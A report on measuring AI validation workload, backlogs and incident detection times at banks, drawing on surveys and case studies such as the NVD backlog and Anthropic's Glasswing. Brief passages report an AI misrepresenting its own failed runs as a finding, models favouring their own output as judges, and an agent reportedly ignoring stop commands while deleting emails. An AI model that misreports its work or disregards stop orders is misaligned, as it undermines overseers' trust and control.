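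Even slow growth in workload is a problem for a team that is already full. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which draws on a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reports that annual validation volumes rose by more than 10% over the past year. With 10% more work and no hiring, the example bank's workload would rise from 96% to about 106% of capacity in a year. AI use may also be growing faster than model counts suggest, because many banks now record AI systems in a separate inventory. In ProSight's survey, the share of institutions doing so rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026.

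### Adding the unregistered systems

The bank's sweep suggested that its register covers about 80% of its AI systems, so it probably has another 100 unlisted. If these have the same mix as the register, 10 are high, 30 medium and 60 low, and their first validations would take 7,200 hours, more than the whole team can supply in a quarter.

If the bank spread this over a year, the work would add 1,800 hours a quarter to the original 6,720 and raise utilisation from 96% to 122%. After that, periodic reviews of the same systems would add 600 hours a quarter, and utilisation would settle at about 105%, based on the first quarter's figures.

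The materiality mix is a guess, and unregistered systems are probably less material than registered ones. If all 100 unregistered systems are of low materiality, their first validations take only 2,000 hours, and utilisation in the catch-up year is 103%. Until the bank finds the systems, it should report the range from 103% to 122% alongside the 96%, and state the assumption behind each figure.

### Staffing surveys

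The best public data on bank validation teams come from consultancies and trade bodies. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, surveyed between July and September 2025. Small banks averaged 58 models, medium banks 132 and large banks 365. These averages exclude the largest outliers, including six large banks with 1,205 to 3,774 models each. Of the small banks, 93% had no more than about ten people dedicated to validation, as did 67% of medium banks. Among large banks, 84% had fewer than 100.

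Deloitte reports staff numbers in wide bands, so its survey does not give a reliable ratio of models to validators. The ratio also depends on how each bank defines a model. Deloitte notes that one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a model, while another counts each default model within it.

Deloitte also asked banks what share of their validation staff works on AI. Three quarters assigned less than 5% of these staff to AI models, but a third of the banks surveyed did not use AI or machine learning models at all. The figure for large banks is more informative because at least 85% of them used such models. Of the large banks, 94% assigned no more than a tenth of their validation staff to AI, which is at most five people at a bank with 50 validators. Whether five are enough depends on how much AI the bank has and how material it is, and the share of staff doesn't measure either.

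Banks of all sizes told ProSight that they lacked the staff to reach their ideal operating state. Most also wanted more support staff who do not validate models. These answers are weak evidence of a shortage, since few department heads would say they have too many people. A 2026 Risk.net study of 44 banks, summarised on the site's *Model Risk* page, found that model risk teams were getting more AI work while their resources stayed flat. This is better evidence because it compares changes in work with changes in resources, although it does not measure either in hours.

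For AI governance more broadly, the surveys more often measure whether institutions have teams or committees than how many people work on them. McKinsey found that 25% of European banks had dedicated teams to validate generative and agentic AI, but only 4% had dedicated tools for it. In ProSight's survey, 28% of institutions made a separate AI committee or working group responsible for AI policy, up from 4% a year earlier, though a new committee does not necessarily add testing capacity.

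A low workload can also result from weak rules. ProSight found that 42% of respondents never validated the AI systems in their separate inventories, and another 38% did so only sometimes. Systems that a bank's policy exempts from validation add no hours to its workload, so utilisation should be reported alongside that policy.

### Safety staff at AI developers

The companies that build AI models publish little about how many people work on safety, so the available counts are outside estimates. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate for four developers in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, and two or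 three were at xAI.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition and gives a much lower number for OpenAI. It counts only full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety research, and estimates 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Hiring between the two estimates may explain part of the thirteenfold gap at OpenAI, but most of it must come from the definition. Some counts also include staff who test a model before release, filter harmful requests or investigate misuse. Anyone tracking these numbers over time should use one definition from one source.

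The 3.4% is also not comparable with the banks' 5%, because Olson's figure is a share of all employees and Deloitte's is a share of people who already work in validation.

### AI as a reviewer

Tools that do part of a validator's job add capacity by reducing the hours each item needs. McKinsey estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50%, and by more with AI agents. A cut of 30% would reduce the example bank's first-quarter workload from 6,720 hours to 4,704, and its utilisation from 96% to 67%. But this is a one-off gain, and with the workload growing by 15% a quarter and capacity by 5%, utilisation would be back at 96% after about four quarters. With a 50% cut, it would take just under eight quarters.

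Banks report more modest gains. In Deloitte's survey, 26% said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, 38% said it had slightly improved it, and 36% saw no effect. Accuracy improved less, with 48% reporting no effect. At the time, banks most often used automation to run statistical tests, which 44% had automated. Newer AI tools can do much more. Still, Deloitte's survey covers results banks had already seen, whereas McKinsey, which advises banks on adopting automation, describes its potential.

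People also have to check the tool's work, and the bank should subtract that time from the saving. Suppose a tool takes over 60% of the work in a validation, and checking and correcting the result takes a person a third as long as doing that work from scratch. The person still spends 40% of the original hours on the rest of the validation and 20% on checking and correcting, so the bank saves 40% of the hours, not 60%. If checking and correcting takes two thirds as long, the bank saves only 20%.

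How much checking a tool needs depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group, tested leading models on its own everyday work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited output length so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A bank that relied on a validation with this mistake could reject a sound system or spend weeks repairing a fault that did not exist. By contrast, Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

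A tool that reviews AI also needs to judge AI-produced work fairly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a bank uses the same model to write a system's documentation and to review it, the reviewer may approve documentation that a person would send back.

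*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in medicine. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. This separates bias from quality, because a good answer should rank highly with every judge. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the names made the preference slightly weaker, so hiding them is not a remedy. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

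Other researchers think much of the apparent self-preference is uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at questions that the judging model had answered wrongly. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be biased, or it may not know the right one. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge voted for that. In reproductions of four earlier papers, uncertainty of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

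The objection is weaker against the medical results, because random errors would lower the ranks of strong answers and raise those of weak ones, and would not favour all eight judges. A bank needs a different remedy for each explanation. If the reviewing model is biased towards its own work, the bank can use a model from another developer or, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, a panel of judges from different model families. If the reviewing model can't identify the right answer, another model may not be able to either, and the bank needs a person or a test with a known result.

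Automated review can be better than human review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 draft academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. The main judge was also an AI, but from a different developer than the reviewer, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews. Much of a validator's job is similar to this task, including reading a developer's documentation and looking for weak assumptions. But King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, and a longer list of good comments would not prove that a bank's systems became safer.

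AI can also help to repair faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a test that the agents had not used. However, each of these faults already had public tests that could score the attempted repairs, and many faults in a bank's AI systems do not. For example, no public benchmark shows whether a complaints chatbot misleads customers about that bank's overdraft fees, so someone has to write one before agents can work on the fault in this way.

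A bank should therefore estimate the hours saved by automation separately for each task. It can count most of the hours saved on running tests with known answers or checking that documents are complete. For open-ended judgements, such as whether a payment agent has too much freedom, it should subtract the time a person spends reviewing the result. Risk.net's study found that many banks are automating tests of generative AI but few let an AI judge approve a system alone, which suggests that banks are already cautious.

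### Scarce skills and the authority to stop a launch

A team can have enough hours overall but too few from people with a particular skill. Suppose only three of the example bank's 20 validators can test generative and agentic systems. Together they have 1,050 hours a quarter. If three of the new high-materiality systems and six of the medium ones are generative or agentic, their validations need 1,500 hours, or 143% of the specialists' hours. The other 17 validators have 5,950 hours for the remaining 5,220 hours of work, a utilisation of 88%. Utilisation for the whole team is still 96%, which does not show the shortage of specialists. The bank should calculate utilisation separately for each skill that takes more than a quarter to hire for or teach.

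Such shortages are common. ProSight found that 55% of the banks it surveyed named a lack of talent as a barrier to expanding validation. Only cost was named more often, by 69%. Deloitte lists skills shortages among the top challenges for banks that use AI. It also found that only 40% of banks had dedicated staff with the expertise to validate models for detecting financial crime, one of the most common uses of AI in banking.

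Hours also don't measure whether the business acts on what validators find. When ProSight asked what happens after a review finds a sufficiently severe problem, only 40% of respondents said their institutions would pause use of the model until someone fixed it. Some of the others may restrict the model or add manual checks, which can be reasonable.

It is even harder to stop using an outside supplier. Of ProSight's respondents, 14% said they stop using a supplier that falls short on documentation or testing, but 96% said they had dropped none for this reason in the past three years. ProSight attributes this to dependence on suppliers, since building the same models in-house can cost too much.

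A bank can measure its validators' authority from its own records. For each launch, it can note whether validators objected, whether it then delayed or changed the launch, and, if not, who overruled them. It can also record how long after a severe finding someone restricts or switches off the system. A year without a delayed launch may mean that developers are submitting good systems or that validators have stopped objecting. To tell which, the bank can have an outside expert re-examine a few systems that passed.

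## Measuring backlogs of validation, audit and repair

In the last three quarters of the year, the example bank's validators fall short by 378, 1,170 and 2,117 hours. If the bank carries this work forward, it ends the year with a backlog of about 3,665 hours of control work. At the fourth quarter's capacity of 8,103 hours, the team would need about 41 days to clear the backlog if no new work arrived.

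The same 3,665 hours could be 12 first validations of high-materiality systems or 73 reviews of medium-materiality ones, and the total does not show which. Late first validations delay launches or lead the bank to launch untested systems, while late reviews leave older systems running without a fresh check. The bank should separately count outstanding first validations, outstanding reviews and known faults it has not repaired.

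### Three queues

| Queue | An item joins when | An item leaves when |
|---|---|---|
| Systems awaiting validation | The developer submits the system, or it goes live without validation | A validator completes the full validation |
| Overdue audits | The date for re-examining a system passes | The reviewer completes the work |
| Known faults not yet repaired | Someone confirms the fault | A retest shows that the repair works in the live system |

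Audits here include both the validators' scheduled reviews and examinations by the bank's internal auditors.

Validators find and retest faults, but developers or outside suppliers repair them, and the 3,665 hours don't include repair work. A bank's list of unrepaired faults can therefore grow even when its validators have time to spare.

For each queue, the bank should report arrivals, completions, the net change, the age of the oldest items and the months needed to clear it. Suppose it starts a quarter with 40 known faults, confirms 25 more and repairs 16. The net change is +9, and 49 faults remain. If the bank then raises its repairs to 32 a quarter while 25 new faults keep arriving, the queue shrinks by 7 a quarter and takes seven quarters, or 21 months, to clear. In general,

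months to clear = open items / (monthly completions − monthly arrivals)

If arrivals equal or exceed completions, the queue will never clear at current rates, and the bank should say so. The example bank is in this position at the end of the year. The 41-day figure is still a useful measure of the backlog's size, but not a forecast of when it will clear. Even if the workload stopped growing, the bank would need about 32 validators to clear the backlog within a year, and it has 23.

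The average age of open items can be misleading because it can fall while the backlog grows. Suppose ten reviews are each 200 days overdue. Over the next month, 30 more fall due and nobody completes any. The average age drops from 200 days to about 69 because the new items are recent. The age of the oldest item rises to 230 days, which better reflects the worsening backlog.

### Little's law

A bank that counts its queue but keeps poor records of dates can estimate the average wait with Little's law, a result that John Little of MIT proved in 1961:

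average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a simple reason why Little's law holds. Each day an item spends in the queue adds one to the number waiting that day and one day to the item's own wait. Suppose four systems wait 10, 20, 30 and 40 days within a 50-day period, a total of 100 days. Dividing that total by the 50 days gives an average of two systems waiting at a time, and dividing it by the four systems gives an average wait of 25 days. Systems arrive at 4 / 50, or 0.08 a day, and multiplying this by the average wait gives the same average number waiting, 0.08 × 25 = 2. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) points out that the argument does not depend on how the lengths of the waits vary.

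The example bank adds 60 systems a quarter, or 20 a month. If an average of 30 are awaiting validation, the average wait is 30 / 20, or 1.5 months. The law also applies to each materiality level separately. If two high-materiality systems arrive each month and an average of five are waiting, the average wait for high-materiality systems is 2.5 months, which the overall figure would not show.

The usual form of Little's law describes a steady state, in which the queue has no lasting tendency to grow or shrink. The equation still holds exactly over a limited period when the queue is growing, as Little shows, but the "average wait" then includes only waiting within that period, not the time unfinished items wait afterwards.

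Little's law can greatly understate the wait in a growing queue. Suppose a new team receives 20 systems a month and validates 15, in order of arrival. After a year, 60 systems are waiting, and the average backlog over the year was 30. Little's law gives an average wait of 30 / 20, or 1.5 months. But the oldest system in the queue has already waited three months, and a system that arrives now has 60 ahead of it, which will take the team four months at 15 a month.

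When the queue is growing, the bank should therefore use the number of open items divided by monthly completions. This estimates how long the newest item will wait, assuming the team keeps its pace and takes items in order. If the team takes urgent items first, the others will wait longer.

### Waiting times near full use

A queue can also be long when a team has enough hours for all its work, because work arrives unevenly and some tasks take much longer than others. For a single reviewer, the standard formula is

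average wait before work starts = average task length × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

At 80% utilisation, the average wait is 0.8 / 0.2, or four task lengths. It rises to nine at 90% and 24 at 96%, because the share of time a reviewer has free to catch up after a busy spell falls from 20% at 80% utilisation to 4% at 96%.

The formula assumes that tasks arrive at random and that the standard deviation of their lengths is about equal to the average. If every task took the same time, the waits would be half as long. The example bank's 100 tasks in the first quarter averaged 67 hours with a standard deviation of 74, which fits the assumption about lengths quite well. One validator takes about 18 days to finish an average task, so 24 task lengths is about 14 months.

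Fortunately, the bank has 20 validators. If they all take work from one shared queue, the waits are much shorter.

| Utilisation | One reviewer | 20 reviewers with one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 task lengths | 0.06 task lengths |
| 90% | 9 task lengths | 0.28 task lengths |
| 96% | 24 task lengths | 1.0 task lengths |

With 20 reviewers at work, one of them finishes a task about once a day, and a new task waits only if all 20 are busy. At 96% utilization, the average wait is about 18 days. Between 80% and 96%, the wait grows about sixteenfold for the team, compared with sixfold for a single reviewer.

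These are long-run averages, so a team that has just reached 96% will see its waits lengthen gradually. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing, so there is no long-run average and the bank has to add up its shortfalls instead, as it does from the second quarter.

The advantage of a large team also disappears if its members can't do each other's work. The bank's three specialists in generative and agentic systems ended the first quarter 450 hours behind, or about 39 days of their time, even though the team as a whole had spare hours.

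### How approvals and extensions hide a backlog

A bank can shorten its validation queue without completing the validations. Suppose it temporarily approves a system to go live for six months while validation continues. If the bank then removes the system from the list of those awaiting validation, the list gets shorter, but the validation still takes just as many hours. Each renewal of the temporary approval postpones that work again.

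Extensions can also reduce the reported number of overdue audits. A bank with 40 overdue reviews can reschedule 30 of them for six months later and report only ten as overdue. SR 26-2 does not prevent this. It also permits urgent use before validation, so a system may never appear in a backlog that counts only formal requests for validation.

These decisions can all be reasonable. A bank may need a new fraud model immediately, and a review of a system due for retirement next month can probably wait. The bank should still measure each item's age from its original due date, show how many times it has extended the deadline, and keep a system in the validation queue until someone finishes the full validation. It should also report how many systems are live without full validation, and for how long. Ten systems that have each run for 90 days before validation add up to 900 days of unvalidated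 use.

A simple check finds most of the hidden items:

closing backlog = opening backlog + arrivals − completions

If the bank starts with 40 overdue reviews, another 25 fall due and staff complete 20, then 45 should remain. If the report shows only 15, the other 30 left the list without being completed, and the bank should explain how.

### The US National Vulnerability Database

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. Contractors add details to each entry, such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects. Security teams use these details to decide what to repair first. Until early 2024, the contractors generally kept up with new entries.

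NIST's processing of security flaws for the National Vulnerability Database almost stopped in February 2024, when the contract for the work lapsed. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes the resulting backlog. About 13,000 flaws were waiting at the start of June 2024, and NIST had said publicly that it would clear them by the end of September. To do that, it needed to process about 6,200 a month, including some 3,250 from the backlog and the rest to keep up with new arrivals. NIST did not process more than 5,000 in any month through the end of 2025. The auditors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300 a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog exceeded 27,000.

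Counting only completed work would have made NIST seem to be keeping up. NIST (2026) says it processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but annual submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. NIST's Harold Booth said at a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

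NIST responded that month by no longer trying to process every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that meet certain criteria, such as those in critical software, and labels the rest "lowest priority". It also moved all backlogged entries from before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Prioritising was sensible, and NIST was open about the change. Still, moving the old entries greatly reduces the number counted as awaiting analysis, even though NIST has not analysed them.

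The new rules came just before an even larger rise in arrivals. In May the inspector general projected that more than 60,000 flaws would arrive in 2026. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by November 9 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That is about 9,100 a month, while NIST had never exceeded 5,000 a month.

Setting priorities also helps only if the team handles the priority items on time. NIST says it has always given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and that none of these remain in the backlog. But the inspector general examined 226 of them and found that NIST had missed a one-weekday standard for 34% of them. A bank should report the age of its high-materiality items separately, since the queue may be empty at the end of a quarter even if items waited a long time during it.

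The earliest warning came before any backlog existed. NIST's managers knew by July 2022, 19 months before the work stopped, that their contractor could not take part in the renewal. The replacement team was not fully trained until November 2024. A bank can get the same warning by listing the dates on which it will lose capacity, such as the end of a validation contract, and comparing them with the time it takes to hire and train replacements. After the lapse, the most useful figure was the monthly rate NIST needed to keep its promise, which was 6,200. In June 2024 that rate already showed that the September date was unrealistic.

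### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

AI has made finding software flaws much faster than repairing them. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2.

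| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages do not form a single line, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of individual findings, which shows fewer repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Of its 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported. The other 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn.

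Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares the two counts. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, and the ledger marks only 217 of these as "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone but does not make its numbers wrong. The better measure of the repair queue is 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Most of the 37,966 candidates have never reached anyone who could repair them, so dividing 217 by that total, which gives 0.6%, is less useful.

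The choice of count matters even more for the trend. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of flaws marked fixed in the ledger rose only from 202 to 217, which looks as if repairs had nearly stopped. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws, which *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put at 421 in September, rose to 629. Repairs were continuing, but far too slowly to keep up with reports. The number of reported flaws without a recorded fix in the ledger more than doubled over the same period, from 2,096 to 4,866, though some of this increase may have happened earlier because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

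Some items in the queue are not faults. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate counts duplicates as valid and does not apply to reports that skipped the review. Severity is uncertain too. Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. A bank that lets an AI tool add faults directly to its repair queue would have the same problem, so it should keep unconfirmed findings in a separate queue and count the hours people spend checking them.

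Removing items can also be legitimate. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November, including the number reported to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to be duplicates, along with some that were withdrawn. A bank should attach a similar explanation to any fall that completions don't account for.

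The earliest warning was the backlog of flaws that had been found but not yet reported. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's models had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and that people had assessed 1,752 of them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and another 827 confirmed ones were still waiting to be reported. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Only 75 of the 530 had been patched, but this was hard to interpret because patches are a lagging indicator, as Anthropic notes, and many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before details become public.

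Companies repaired flaws in their own code much faster. In the same update, Anthropic said that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster mainly because they did not have to go through outside maintainers. A bank should therefore separate the faults it can repair itself from those that need a supplier. Faults in the second group should stay open until the bank has installed and tested the supplier's patch. This part of the queue may grow quickly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned that firms' existing controls cannot keep up with the cyber risks that AI is revealing (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

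### Medical device certification in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires most devices above the lowest risk class to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess them. Older devices needed new certificates too, so much of the work came at once. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives running totals from regular surveys of the notified bodies.

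| Date | Applications | Certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 1,616 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 17,540 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The difference only approximates the size of the queue, because applications include those that the bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, as well as 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. A few bodies also changed how they count, so total applications fell slightly after June 2025. These changes may explain part of the improvement since then.

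The true queue is probably well below the difference in the table. Little's law gives a rough check, since it estimates the average wait by dividing the length of a queue by its arrival rate. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the difference was fairly steady at around 17,000, and about 580 applications arrived each month. If all 17,000 had been waiting, the average wait would have been about 30 months. For a certificate that covers both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, 51% of the notified bodies report taking 13 to 18 months after a contract is signed, and 31% report taking 19 to 24. Signing usually takes less than two months.

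Percentage growth in certificates is also a poor guide to output. RAPS (2026), citing an industry survey, reports that certificates doubled in 2024, from 5,727 to 11,292, but grew by only 45% in 2025, to 16,453. These appear to be running totals, because as annual figures they would add up to far more than the 18,010 certificates in existence. If so, the bodies issued about 5,600 in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025, a slight fall, and most of the apparent slowdown comes from dividing by a larger total.

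More assessors would solve only part of the problem. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they receive are complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that, on average, manufacturers account for 58% of the time an application takes and notified bodies for 42%. A bank can measure the same split by recording each day whether a validation is waiting for the validator or the developer. If most validations are waiting for developers to supply missing documents, hiring validators will shorten the wait less than the bank expects.

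The EU also gave manufacturers more time. Notified bodies had long faced more assessments than their resources allowed, until the EU relaxed the timelines, according to Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*. The extra time helped keep older devices available to patients and reduced the number of manufacturers about to miss a deadline. Meanwhile, the gap between applications and certificates more than doubled, from 7,867 in March 2023 to its peak in June 2025.

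Here the net change was the earliest warning sign. Between February and May 2021, manufacturers filed 881 applications and notified bodies issued 116 certificates. That gap alone was weak evidence of a backlog, because a process that takes more than a year always starts with many applications and few certificates. But the gap widened in every survey through October 2022, when the first applications were 20 months old. The number of certificates grew almost ninefold over the same period, so certificate counts alone would have suggested rapid progress.

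## Measuring how fast incidents are detected and contained

A bank's list of known faults can be empty while one of its loan models wrongly refuses applicants every day, because staff add a fault only after someone confirms it. So the bank also needs to measure how long faults do harm before anyone notices, and how long staff then take to stop them.

### Incidents and near misses

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of harm that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

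A bank can define an incident more simply as any event where an AI system's output, action or failure harms someone or breaks a law. This includes events where the system works as designed, such as a fraud filter freezing the accounts of customers who have just moved abroad.

A near miss is a fault that would have caused an incident if a person, another control or luck had not prevented it. If a payment agent proposes to pay a supplier twice and the approver refuses, that is a near miss. The approver may reject many proposals for trivial reasons, so the bank should count only the rejections that prevented an incident. It should count near misses separately from incidents, because there is no harm to contain and staff can easily leave them unreported.

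Some cases fall on the border between an incident and a near miss. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects cases from the news, classes this as an incident, but a bank might reasonably call it a near miss. The bank should write down its rule for such cases and apply it consistently.

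### The five timestamps

Suppose a supplier changes the format of its income data, and a bank's loan model starts to read some part-time workers' incomes as zero.

| Timestamp | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The first harmful output or action | March 3: the model wrongly refuses its first applicant |
| Detection | The bank first receives evidence of the fault | April 14: a branch reports strange refusals |
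| Classification | Someone decides that this is an incident and how serious it is | April 16 |
| Containment | The harm stops growing | April 17: staff take over all applications from part-time workers |
| Repair | A retest shows that the fix works in the live system | May 12 |

Time to detect is 42 days and time to contain is three days. If the model wrongly refuses 40 people a day, it refuses 1,680 before detection and 120 between detection and containment. Halving the time to detect would spare 840 people, while halving the time to contain would spare 60.

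For a fast-acting agent, containment time can matter more than detection time. A payment agent that sends 30 wrong payments a minute will send 60 before an alert sounds at two minutes, and another 600 if staff then take 20 minutes to revoke its access. The bank should record detection and containment times for such systems to the minute.

Time to detect should end at the first alert or complaint that described the problem, even if nobody acted on it. Suppose a refused applicant had complained on March 20 and staff had filed the letter as routine. Time to detect would then be 17 days and time to contain 28. The total would still be 45 days, but the figures would show that most of the delay came from how the bank handled the complaint.

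Containment should be dated from when the harm stopped growing, not from when someone ordered a stop, because the order may not work. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop. The case appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection described in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

### Dating faults that have no clear start

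A wrong payment happens at an exact time, but many AI faults develop gradually or become visible only across many decisions, so the bank often has to work out afterwards from its logs when the fault began.

When accuracy declines gradually, the bank needs to decide in advance how much loss counts as a fault. Suppose a fraud filter caught 90% of fraud when validators tested it, and the bank sets the limit at 85%. After discovering a problem, staff can recalculate the catch rate for each past week and date the fault's start to the first week of the lasting fall below 85%. With 400 frauds a week, a filter that still catches 90% will almost never fall below the limit by chance. With 50 a week, it will do so about one week in eight, so the bank should use longer periods. Staff may also need to revise the date later, because customers can take weeks to report fraud and borrowers can take months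 to default.

Bias rarely shows in a single decision, so the bank can compare approval rates, for each version of the model, between applicants who have similar finances but belong to different groups. If a gap first appears with the version that went live on June 1, the incident started with that version's first unfair refusal. If every version has the gap, the incident may go back to the system's launch several years earlier.

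When a chatbot gives wrong advice, staff can find when the incident started by searching stored conversations for the first wrong answer. Suppose a bank raises its overdraft fee on May 1, nobody updates the document its chatbot uses, and a customer first asks about the fee on May 3. The fault dates from May 1, but the incident starts on May 3. Without stored conversations, staff could ask the old version of the chatbot the same question, but the supplier may have withdrawn it. They would also need to ask many times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

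Sometimes the logs give only a range for the time to detect. If a system passed a test on March 1, gave its first known bad output on March 29 and came under suspicion on April 10, the time to detect is between 12 and 40 days. The bank should record both figures, because counting only from the first known bad output would always give the shorter, more flattering one.

These measurements depend on logs that record the time, input, output, model version, instructions and data sources, and on how long the bank keeps them. If it deletes logs after 90 days and has no other evidence, it cannot date any fault to more than 90 days before the investigation, so its slowest detections will look faster than they were.

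### The bias from incidents not yet found

Suppose ten AI incidents begin at the example bank between January and March. The bank finds six of them after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 days. It finds the other four after 60, 80, 100 and 120 days, between April 21 and May 21. The average time to detect depends on when the bank calculates it.

| Date of report | Incidents found | Mean days to detect | Median | Longest |
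|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |
| April 30 | 7 | 11.1 | 3 | 60 |
| May 15 | 9 | 28.7 | 4 | 100 |
| May 31 | 10 | 37.8 | 5 | 120 |

The board would see an average of three days at the end of the quarter, when the true average was 37.8 days. The calculation would be correct, but a report written soon after a quarter ends can include only incidents that the bank found quickly.

The final median of five days depends less on when the bank calculates it, but it barely reflects how long the slow cases took. It would still be five days if the last four incidents had each taken two years to find. The bank should therefore report the distribution, which here is six incidents found within a week, none between a week and a month, and four after two months or more.

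Grouping incidents by the date of discovery also makes detection look faster when AI use is growing. Suppose the bank doubles its use of AI in the second quarter, and 20 incidents begin with the same pattern of delays as before. By the end of June, the bank has found 12 of the new incidents, after three days on average, and the four slow ones from the first quarter, which took 360 days in total. The average for incidents found in the second quarter is (12 × 3 + 360) / 16, or about 25 days. Without growth, it would have been 37.8 days. The average is a third lower only because there were more recent incidents that the bank could find quickly.

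The bank should instead group incidents by the quarter in which they began, and update each group as more are discovered. To compare two quarters fairly, it should look at each one the same length of time after it ended, for example six months.

### Estimating unfinished cases

Some incidents are known but not yet contained when the bank writes its report. Leaving them out makes containment look faster than it is, because the difficult ones stay open longest. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include them. It treats an incident that has been open for five days as one that takes more than five days to contain.

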